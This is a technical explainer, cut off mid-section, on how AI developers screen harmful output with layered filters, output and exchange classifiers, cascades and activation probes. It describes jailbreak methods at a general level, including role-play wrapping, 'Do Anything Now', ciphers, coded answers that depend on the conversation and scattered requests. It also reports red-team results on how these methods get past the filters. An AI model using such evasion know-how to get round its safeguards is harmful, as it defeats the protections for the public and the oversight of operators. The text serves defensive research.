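# Output classifiers and jailbreak libraries as layered safeguards against harmful AI output

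## What the filters screen for and where they sit

An output classifier is a separate model that scores what a generative AI model produces, so that the company running the system can block outputs that score too high. A jailbreak library is a maintained collection of techniques for getting past such safeguards, which testers combine with harmful requests to see what gets through. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators use classifiers to keep users from obtaining material such as weapons instructions, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The classifier is one layer of defence, and the other layers use different information and can take different action.

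These filters apply to hosted models, which a company runs on its own machines and users reach through an app or a programming interface. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without any filters. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times report, says that a recent tool also removes the model's trained refusals with very little effort.

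### One request from start to finish

When a user asks a hosted model how to purify a toxin, the first check is on the user's account. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, OpenAI vets people who defend computer systems. Those it approves get fewer classifier refusals in work such as malware analysis, though the safeguards still block credential theft. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, the company later set up two tiers, one for defensive work and one that also covers offensive tasks. Anthropic has verification programmes for security work and the life sciences, as its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. An access check helps establish who is asking, which later layers can hardly work out from the text, but it doesn't assess the question itself.

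The input classifier comes next and scores the request for harm. On Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, the classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, such as its memory, search results and files. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. Fable 5 usually hands a blocked biology request to the weaker Claude Opus 5, and one about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8, rather than refusing outright. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar system for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, whose monitors route high-risk traffic to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. Rerouting makes sense when the danger comes from abilities that the strongest model has and the weaker one lacks, because a legitimate user who trips the filter still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower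 quality.

If the request passes, the model may still decline. Companies use reinforcement learning to train the model to refuse, typically with thousands of requests it should not answer, from which it learns to recognise others. This training is only partly effective. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, its flagship GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The model has access to the whole conversation, and unlike a filter it can answer the harmless part of a question and leave out the rest.

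The output classifier checks whatever the model writes. Chatbots send their answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a filter that waited for the full text would delay the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's paper on a pair of such filters, describes an output classifier that predicts at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Once its score passes a set level, the system stops the answer midway. When the team paid outsiders to try to break the system, one participant appeared to have beaten it outright, but an investigation found that a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

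An output classifier that reads only the answer cannot interpret one that makes sense only alongside the question. For that reason, Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block requests that try to set up a code. OpenAI has also added classifiers that read the model's internal states while it generates an answer, so input and output filters are less clearly separated than they used to be.

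Account monitoring comes last and covers the most activity, since it can connect many conversations. It flags suspicious users for review, which can lead to a ban, but it cannot take back text that a user has already received. The Spokesman-Review reported that Anthropic used this kind of monitoring to discover that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Monitoring results also affect the first safeguard, since OpenAI's model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

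### The pipeline as a formula

Write *q* for the query, *m* for the model and *m(q)* for its answer. Let *f* be the input classifier's score and *g* the output classifier's score, with thresholds $\tau_f$ and $\tau_g$. The system releases the answer only if both scores are low enough:

$$\text{release } m(q) \iff f(q) < \tau_f \;\text{ and }\; g(m(q)) < \tau_g$$

In every other case, the user gets a refusal or a weaker model's reply. Trained refusal has no separate term because it is part of *m*. When the model declines, *m(q)* is a harmless sentence and passes. When an answer streams, the condition on *g* has to hold for each prefix of the text as it is sent.

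To say what an attacker needs, one more function is necessary. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of filters against jailbreaks, use a judge *J* that returns "true" if an answer fulfils a harmful goal *G*. They define success against an input check and an output check separately. Put together, an attack on a system with both succeeds exactly when

$$f(q) < \tau_f \;\text{ and }\; g(m(q)) < \tau_g \;\text{ and }\; J(m(q), G) = \text{true}$$

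The attacker looks for the query most likely to meet all the conditions at once. Models choose their words partly at random, so a query that fails once may work on a later try. Requiring all the conditions favours the defender, who needs only one to fail. The size of that advantage depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes, which the formula does not capture.

### Why one detector will not do

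Ideally *g* would be high exactly when *J* is true. What that demands of a detector varies a good deal with the harm.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the harmful output is accurate information in text. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert serious help only if it answers the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way, and if its answers are detailed, specific and reliable, since the non-expert cannot check them. A vague or wrong answer about a nerve agent does much less damage than a correct one, so the detector has to weigh an answer's meaning and detail, not just its topic. The written rules behind their chemical-weapons filter permit explaining high-school chemistry but not scaling up the production of restricted chemicals.

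CSAM is different because the file itself is illegal, regardless of its accuracy or what the viewer intends to do next. For known files, a company can use hash matching, which compares a compact fingerprint of the file with those of known illegal files. OpenAI's (2025) overview of its safety work includes hash matching and blocklists among its guardrails. A newly generated image has no earlier fingerprint to match, so the company needs a classifier that analyzes the image itself. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of the company's technical safety documents, includes a model card for a CSAM image classifier, separate from the system card for its image generator.

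Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is harder to screen for in one respect, because the harm depends on consent, which the image does not show. The same image may be unobjectionable if the person in it agreed and abusive if she did not, so no classifier can separate the two cases from *m(q)* alone. The operator has to rely on proxies, such as whether the request names a real person or includes a photograph of one, or else block all sexual images of recognisable people, including those made with consent.

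In 2026 offensive cyber requests became a fourth major category. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reported in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that by February every member firm had published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. That month OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability. In September it placed Astra one level up, at "Critical", which means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws and build exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

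Whether a cyber request is harmful can also depend on consent. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts these requests into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. Penetration testing, in which a hired expert attacks a client's network to find its weak points, counts as high-risk dual use. Whether it is a crime depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the code may not show either. This is probably why access checks are most developed in this category. Anthropic also wants to block requests to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, so a request the filter should block today may be one it should allow once other models improve.

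### Terms

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, such as wrapping a forbidden question in a role-play. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues give "Do Anything Now", a widely shared prompt, as an instance. Studies use different criteria for universality, so a technique can qualify in one study and fail in another. Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up, required detailed answers to all eight of its questions. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026 on CBRN, explosives and cyber requests, and counted any attack that succeeded on more than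 three quarters of the requests in a domain.

The *threshold* is the score above which a classifier blocks a request or passes it on for closer inspection. *Recall* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it flags wrongly. If a classifier flags 90 of 100 harmful requests, its recall is 90%. If it also flags 99 of 9,900 harmless requests, its false positive rate is only 1%, but more than half of the requests it flags are harmless. Lowering the threshold usually raises both recall and the false positive rate, and never lowers either. Anthropic deliberately lowered the threshold for Fable 5, giving it a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so a cyber request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

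The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that yield harmful output despite the safeguards. Kumari reported in *Explained* in November 2026 that in one of Anthropic's tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, this rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from the share of attempts that pass the filter, which is always at least as high because the model may refuse a request that the filter let through. A reader who confuses the two will think the filter is worse than the system it belongs to, or that the system is worse than it is.

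A *static test* uses attacks fixed beforehand, while an *adaptive attacker* changes its attempts according to how the defence responds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of test, each run on the model without its production classifiers. For the static test, attacker models wrote prompts designed to break earlier GPT models. Those models scored worse, as OpenAI says is to be expected, so the comparison somewhat favours Astra. To check that Astra had not just learned the patterns of the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

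In the adaptive test, the attackers could read each answer and change course over several turns, and the model passed at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. That is a severe standard, and arithmetic shows why. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than this. A system can therefore have a low attack success rate on a static test even if a patient person can get through it in an afternoon.

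### A short history

The simplest filters matched words against a list. A word list treats a school essay on gas warfare the same way as a request for the gas, and it misses harmful text that avoids the listed words.

Toxicity scoring replaced the list with a statistical estimate. Google's Perspective API, for instance, uses machine learning to estimate the probability that a comment is toxic, threatening or insulting. At launch, it gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. According to Google's developer guidance, words such as "gay" or "muslim" appear more often in abusive comments, and a classifier trained on unbalanced data can learn to score the word itself as toxic.

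With chatbots, people began writing text specifically to defeat the safeguards. Some early filters measured a prompt's perplexity, which is roughly how improbable the text is according to a language model. This caught the unreadable strings that one family of automated attacks produced, but Wang and colleagues note that it was of little use against anything else.

Filters that are themselves language models can judge what a passage means and can learn a new rule from few examples. In Google's demonstration, a small model trained on only 200 labelled comments reached an F1 score of 0.80 at spotting hate speech (F1 combines the share of hate speech caught with the share of flags that are correct). Sharma and colleagues had a language model write the training examples from a set of written rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy when it runs, so a team can change the policy without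 retraining the model, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes. This approach is slower. In its technical report on the model, OpenAI says that a dedicated classifier may still do better on complex risks, and that on its own platform it uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content the slower model should check.

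## How an output classifier for text is trained and run

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers are a good example because Sharma and colleagues published the written rules, the loss function and many of the experiments behind the design, though they withheld some details for security. They first built a prototype that screened for content about CBRN weapons, and outsiders attacked it in a paid contest. They then built a leaner version that screens only for chemical weapons. The automated tests and most of the design experiments are about this second version.

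### From written rules to training examples

The method starts from a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary English that define which content is forbidden and which is allowed. The forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the agents in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the most tightly controlled group, as well as ways around export controls and suppliers' checks. The allowed list is far longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as how soap and batteries work, and harmless requests of every other kind, such as making a sandwich. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a fake ID, because this filter is meant to catch only chemical weapons content. If the team had labelled forgery as harmful, the classifier would have learned to spot wrongdoing in general, which is a vaguer target. In an example from Anthropic's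 announcement, the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

Classifiers trained on examples generated from the allowed list were over 40% more robust than classifiers whose only harmless training text came from a general pool. This is probably because a classifier that mistakes a chemistry lesson for a weapons recipe needs a very high threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users, and at that threshold it misses many disguised attacks.

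A language model then turns the rules into examples. The team used a *helpful-only* model, which has learned to answer requests but not to refuse harmful ones. It wrote requests in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to each. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and refusals labeled as harmful answers would train the classifier to flag refusals, so another model removed the mislabeled ones.

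Other developers use similar methods. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen Team describes a family of open filters trained on more than 1.19 million examples, some written by people and some by models. Models with safety training rarely write unsafe text, so the team took unsafe answers from *base models*, which have only learned to continue text. It also paired unsafe requests with safe ones in almost the same words, such as making a bomb and making a cake, so that the filter would not learn to treat "make" as a danger sign. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes a similar method for hate speech, using sentence templates that become hateful or harmless depending on whether the blank is filled with a group of people or an object. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier OpenAI model's area under the precision-recall curve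 for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

The next step is *augmentation*, which means rewriting each example in many ways that preserve its meaning and therefore its label. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased examples, changed the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and recast examples in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. Robustness generally rose with the number of different rewrites, the amount of training data, and the size of the classifier.

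The prototype also used examples from a model that generated new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The team dropped these examples from the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly benign ones were so close to the forbidden categories that they mostly added noise. This suggests that more adversarial data isn't always better.

The team also added a fixed pool of harmless requests and answers, collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations. It then fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to separate the two classes. It started from the base version because versions with chat training did worse. Sharma and colleagues suspect that chat training had already taught the model a different definition of harm. For example, a chatbot may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, while the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

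### Scoring an answer while it streams

The output classifier's forecast for the *complete* answer changes as the text grows. In an invented example, a model starts to answer a request to purify a restricted chemical, and the operator has set the threshold at 0.60.

| Answer so far | Score |
|---|---|
| Purification | 0.08 |
| Purification of this compound takes | 0.17 |
| Purification of this compound takes three stages. Begin by | 0.42 |
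| Purification of this compound takes three stages. Begin by dissolving the crude product in | 0.71 |

When the classifier's score reaches 0.71, the system stops the answer, before the user learns which solvent to use. Nothing in the text up to that point is dangerous. A filter that reacted only to harmful text already shown would not have stopped the answer until it had named the solvent, and perhaps the temperature and timing as well.

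The score comes from a *value head*, a small added layer that converts the classifier's internal state at each token into a number *z*. The sigmoid function σ then squeezes *z* into a probability between 0 and 1. Each training example has a single label *y*, which is 1 if the full text is harmful and 0 if it is not, and every opening stretch of the text inherits that label. For a text of *T* tokens, training minimises

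$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum is the main part of the loss. Its binary cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, penalises a score $p$ by $-\ln p$ if the text is harmful and by $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is harmless. If the invented answer turns out to be harmful, its four scores receive penalties of 2.53, 1.77, 0.87 and 0.34, so the low early scores are penalised most. This trains the classifier to recognise where an answer is heading as soon as the text reveals it. Harmless answers that begin the same way push the early scores down. If one in five training answers with a given opening turns out harmful, the score that minimises the penalty at that point is 0.2. The other term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Its weight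 depends on λ, and including it helps to prevent overfitting.

There is a mismatch between this penalty and the way the filter runs. Suppose a harmless answer gets scores of 0.05, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05 at four points. Token by token, the classifier made one mistake and recovered, for a total penalty of 1.12. In use there is no recovery, because the system has already cut the answer off at 0.60. Sharma and colleagues therefore also used the highest score so far, which runs 0.05, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and gives a penalty of 2.80. This teaches the classifier to avoid brief spikes, but it makes training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token receives any correction. They moved gradually from one method to the other:

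$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises in a straight line to 1, which it reaches three quarters of the way through training.

The input classifier uses ordinary next-token prediction. A prompt describes the task, and the model completes a sentence saying whether the text is harmful. In a comparison by Sharma and colleagues, this method did better than a value head for inputs and, by a smaller margin, for outputs. They still kept the value head for outputs because it makes streaming simpler. The classifier can also store its computations for earlier tokens, so scoring each new one takes little compute.

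Stopping an answer midway helps only if it happens before the text becomes harmful. The team tested this on 10,000 full answers from jailbreak attempts. Where the output classifier had made the block, they cut the answer at the token that crossed the threshold and asked a language model whether the fragment was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The main evaluation scored whole answers, so it would have counted these as successful blocks.

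### The automated evaluation

The team disguised ten questions about chemical weapons by combining known techniques, which it took from published research, its own red-teaming, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. It discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, because a disguise that garbled the question would otherwise count as a success for the filter. A language model graded the results. To count as a successful jailbreak, an answer had to meet several conditions, including covering at least a quarter of the topics found in an unguarded model's answers.

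In Anthropic's 10,000-prompt test, the input and output classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. No single jailbreak got answers to all ten questions. The fine-tuned classifiers also let fewer attacks through, refused less harmless traffic and cost less to run than three filters the team made by giving the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions, with or without worked examples.

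How far to trust the 4.4% depends on how new the attacks were. Some of the disguises overlapped with those in the training data, so Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts that used only unfamiliar ones. They present the drop from 86% to under 5% as a result on such held-out attempts, which is better evidence than a test on familiar material. However, they chose the thresholds to catch as many attacks in their jailbreak dataset as possible within set limits on false alarms, which may make the result look somewhat better than it is. The test also used a fixed set of attacks that did not adapt to the classifier.

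On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's consumer service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The sample was too small to distinguish that increase from chance.

The team estimated from Anthropic's prices and 1,000 real exchanges that compute rose by 23.7%. The exchanges averaged 19,323 tokens of input and only 607 of output, since users paste in long documents and carry on long conversations. Both classifiers run on the same small model, so the compute each one uses depends mostly on how much text it reads. By these averages, the input classifier reads about 97% of the text, so the output classifier would account for less than one percentage point of the increase.

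These results come from the first-generation system. The follow-up system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged only 0.05% of production traffic, partly because it passes suspicious exchanges to a better classifier before refusing.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Most developers use a general moderation model instead of training their own filter. OpenAI offers a free one called omni-moderation-latest. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced it as a classifier built on GPT-4o. It accepts text and images and gives a probability for each of 13 categories. Mozilla.ai's page *OpenAI Moderation* lists the categories, which include hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit activity, several of them with subdivisions.

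OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* explains that a single request can return an answer together with scores for the prompt and the answer. The service doesn't block anything itself, so the developer's software has to check the scores before showing the answer. The guide also warns that a refusal can still trigger a flag. A developer who blocks everything flagged would therefore sometimes suppress a good refusal.

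The 13 categories are fixed, and a developer whose policy differs can only adjust the thresholds. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) attributes this to how such classifiers learn. People label thousands of examples under a policy, but the classifier is trained only on the labeled examples and has to infer the policy from them. A gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating would need to collect and label its own examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum can instead write a paragraph defining cheating and supply it with each post, and the model reasons about whether the post fits the definition before giving a verdict. The developer can read that reasoning, which helps when the policy is ambiguous.

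OpenAI trained the internal model behind this approach, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts. When the company launches a new product, it often starts with a strict policy and loosens it as it learns how people use the product. Safety reasoning can require a lot of compute, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy scores for models given several policies at once. A case counted as right only if the model's verdict was correct under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of cases right, the smaller one 43.6%, GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Accuracy on each individual policy can be much higher than these scores. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of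 the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

Qwen3Guard's categories of harm are fixed, but the developer can decide whether to allow text that the model labels *controversial* rather than safe or unsafe. To find controversial examples, the Qwen Team trained a strict model and a lenient one on different mixes of safe and unsafe text, then applied the label where the two models disagreed.

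The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for several of these models. ToxicChat consists of user requests to a chatbot, and OpenAI released the other public set in 2022. The last column gives the average score on seven English test sets of model answers. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Controversial text counts as unsafe under "strict" and safe under "loose".

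| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 set | Average on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta, 8B) | 53.8 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, 12B) | 51.3 | 73.5 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma (Google, 27B) | 72.9 | 80.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 79.3 | 82.9 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 79.9 | 82.9 | not reported |

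OpenAI measured its own two models, using policies it had written or adapted for the purpose, and the Qwen Team measured all the other models, including its own. Small gaps between the two groups' scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. The Qwen Team's comparison also leaves out OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

The strict and loose rows come from the same model, but their F1 scores differ by about 14 points on ToxicChat and 12 on OpenAI's set. Both sets have permissive labels, which suit the loose mode. Aegis has stricter labels, and there the strict mode scores 91.4 and the loose mode 76.0. An F1 score therefore depends on how closely the model's definition of harm matches the labellers', as well as on how good the model is at finding harm.

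This also affects the headline ranking. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for the 8B model on English requests, but it picked the better mode for each test set. A developer usually has to choose one mode without knowing which test set's labels will best fit the traffic. With a single mode throughout, the model averages 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, another open filter. The choice of mode hardly matters for answers, where Qwen3Guard keeps a clear lead. That fits the Qwen Team's observation that test sets disagree more about requests than about answers. Some labellers would allow a borderline request and rely on the model to respond sensibly, while others would block it.

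### Whole answers and single tokens

Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard-Gen judge finished answers. An operator who wants to intervene earlier can run such a model repeatedly as the text grows, but this takes more computation. If the filter rereads everything after every 32 tokens, an answer of 608 tokens needs 19 checks, which together cover 6,080 tokens, ten times the length of the answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token once, and the team found that its running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the answer. However, it is somewhat less accurate. On English answers, the average for the 8B model falls from 83.9 to 81.1, with the better mode chosen each time.

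A streaming filter needs training labels for individual tokens, and the Qwen Team's labels differ from Anthropic's in an important way. Sharma and colleagues gave every token the label of the whole text, which makes the classifier a forecaster. The Qwen Team tried to find the token at which an answer *becomes* unsafe. For each opening $P_i$, which ends at token *i*, several models wrote *k* continuations $R_{i,j}$. The token became a candidate if

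$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\,P_i \oplus R_{i,j} \text{ is unsafe or controversial}\,\big] \ge 0.85$$

where ⊕ joins the two pieces of text. A high share isn't conclusive, because some models drift into harmful text from an innocent opening. A further model therefore judged $P_i$ as it stood, without guessing what would come next, and the boundary fell at the first token where both checks agreed.

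In the invented purification answer, this boundary would probably fall a few words after the point where Anthropic's method stops. Qwen's labels have the advantage that an answer that only starts in a worrying direction is still labelled safe until harmful content appears. StreamGuard, the filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), returns to forecasting, and the paper compares it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which detects the boundary. *NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming filter that needs no token-level labels.

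Scoring every token also creates many chances for error. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and these errors are independent. Over an answer of 607 tokens, the chance of at least one false flag is about 6%. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore flags an answer only when it scores two consecutive tokens as unsafe, which under the same assumption makes a false flag extremely rare. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are strongly related, so the real gain must be smaller. Tests differ in how they count flags. *NExT-Guard* runs each streaming filter under its default trigger rule and counts an answer as unsafe if the filter triggers even once.

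To measure how quickly the filter flags unsafe text, the Qwen Team asked people to mark the first sentence in which each of 813 answers became unsafe or controversial. The filter's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. Another 569 samples included the model's reasoning, which tends to be long and disorderly, before its answer. The filter caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of these samples.

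### Text that depends on the conversation

An attacker can't address an output-only classifier directly, because it reads only what the model writes. A usable recipe also looks much the same whatever trick produced it. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifiers did even better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones. They suggest that the disguises were new to the input classifier but left the answers fairly ordinary, and that some disguises damaged the answers in ways that looked suspicious.

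A classifier that reads only the model's output can miss harm in an answer whose meaning depends on the question. "The second one, but keep it cold and double the time" could be advice about bread dough or about a nerve agent. Attackers can exploit this by having the model answer in terms that are defined only elsewhere in the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that such answers got past Anthropic's first-generation output classifier. The input classifier was meant to catch the set-up, but it has to recognise the code before there is any answer to examine. Some attacks scattered the harmful request through harmless material, and it often became detectable only once the model had begun to put the pieces together.

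Disguising an answer usually makes it worse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one disguising attack and 32.3% under another. Neither attack relied on meanings that only the prompt could supply, so these results are indirect evidence about attacks that do. The gap between the two attacks' scores is still a bad sign for the defender, because an attacker can keep looking for disguises that lower accuracy even less. Anthropic responded by replacing the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

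## Classifiers that read the whole exchange, cascades and activation probes

Attackers can split up or disguise harmful content so that the request and the answer each look harmless on their own. A classifier that reads the whole exchange makes this harder, but it takes more compute to run. Much of the engineering in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic's team presented at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, went into reducing that compute without letting more attacks through.

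### Scoring the answer in context

An exchange classifier first scores the request, as an input classifier does, before the model answers. As the model writes, the classifier scores the growing answer in batches of tokens, each time together with the whole preceding conversation. In the earlier notation, the output score *g(m(q))* becomes *g(q, m(q))*, and the system stops the answer if this score crosses the threshold. Like the earlier output classifier, the exchange classifier reuses stored computations for text it has already read.

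A classifier that reads the whole conversation scores an instruction to keep "the second one" cold differently in a chat about nerve agents than in one about bread. It can also catch a harmful request split into scattered pieces once the model begins to put them together.

Anthropic's team used an input classifier as an exchange classifier without training it specially for the task. The classifier had been fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a constitution covering all CBRN weapons. For comparison, the team rebuilt the first-generation design, which paired an input classifier of the same kind with an output classifier based on a smaller internal model. It set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million chat logs, so that neither could look more robust just by blocking more. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute because the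 larger model also had to read the answers. The team could have kept an output-only classifier as a further check, but preferred the simpler arrangement.

### The red-team protocol

To compare designs, the team paid outsiders to attack them. Participants were given a guarded model and looked for a single technique that would get it to answer eight questions about CBRN weapons in detail. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

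Language models graded the answers against a rubric, a checklist of key information. To write the rubric for each question, the team first collected answers from models without safeguards. A participant's answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the unguarded model's rubric score. A technique counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got more than five of the eight questions answered at this level, and as a universal jailbreak if it got all eight.

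The campaigns differed in size, so the team's main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. The team counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This excluded people who had signed up for free access to the model and used it for something else.

Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the rebuilt first-generation system over 695,000 queries. Four were universal, and participants estimated that each took an average of 27 hours to find. Participants found 2 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries. One was universal, and its finder reported 100 hours of work. The number of vulnerabilities found per query fell by slightly more than half.

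### Cascades

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, and a large classifier is an expensive way to establish that. In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate, costlier one. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of running each stage on an average exchange, and $e$ is the share that the first stage escalates, the expected cost is

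$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

The team's first stage used about a third as much compute as its second, which the team had fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic to the second. Taking $c_2$ as 1, the cascade uses 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433, less than half the compute of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's total.

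A cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so the user doesn't get a refusal when the first stage alone flags a harmless exchange. The team could therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data. But if the first stage misses 5% of attacks, the cascade misses at least 5%, however good the second stage is. In a system of several independent checks, by contrast, any one check can block a request.

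The cascade did about as well as the single exchange classifier in the red-team campaign, with 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. No participant found a technique that elicited sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, although expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did.

Compute use fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. Most of this reduction came from the newer second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline, which would have cut compute use by a factor of 3 without a cascade. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives.

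Under this formula, halving the escalated share would reduce total compute by only about 12%, while a first stage that used no compute would reduce it by 77%.

### Linear probes

A probe comes close to costing nothing because it reuses work that the guarded model has already done. At each layer of its network, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it needs in order to choose the next word. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

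$$p(y=1 \mid x_{1:t}) = \sigma\big(W^\top \psi_t + b\big)$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the exchange up to token *t*, $\psi_t$ is the vector of activations at that token, *W* is the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which the earlier output classifier also uses. Anthropic's probe joins the activations from every layer into one long $\psi_t$. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks in a fixed test set succeeded, and the probe did worse with fewer layers.

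The team illustrates the savings in computation with two of Google's open models. A probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. An external classifier the size of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

**Smoothing.** To keep one stray high score from stopping a harmless answer, the team trained the probe on an average of the raw scores, before the sigmoid, over a sliding window of the last *M* tokens:

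$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\big)$$

Suppose four tokens in a row have raw scores of −3, −3, 4 and −3. The third score alone would mean a 98% probability of harm, but the average of the four is −1.25, which means 22%. The team got the best results with a window of about 16 tokens, and shorter and much longer windows did worse. In live use, the team replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score with the previous average, so the system stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

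**The softmax-weighted loss.** As with the first-generation output classifier, an ordinary loss would teach a probe to score a harmless opening at 0.5 if half the exchanges that begin that way later turn into weapons recipes. The team's remedy was to weight each token's penalty by how strongly the probe already suspects harm there:

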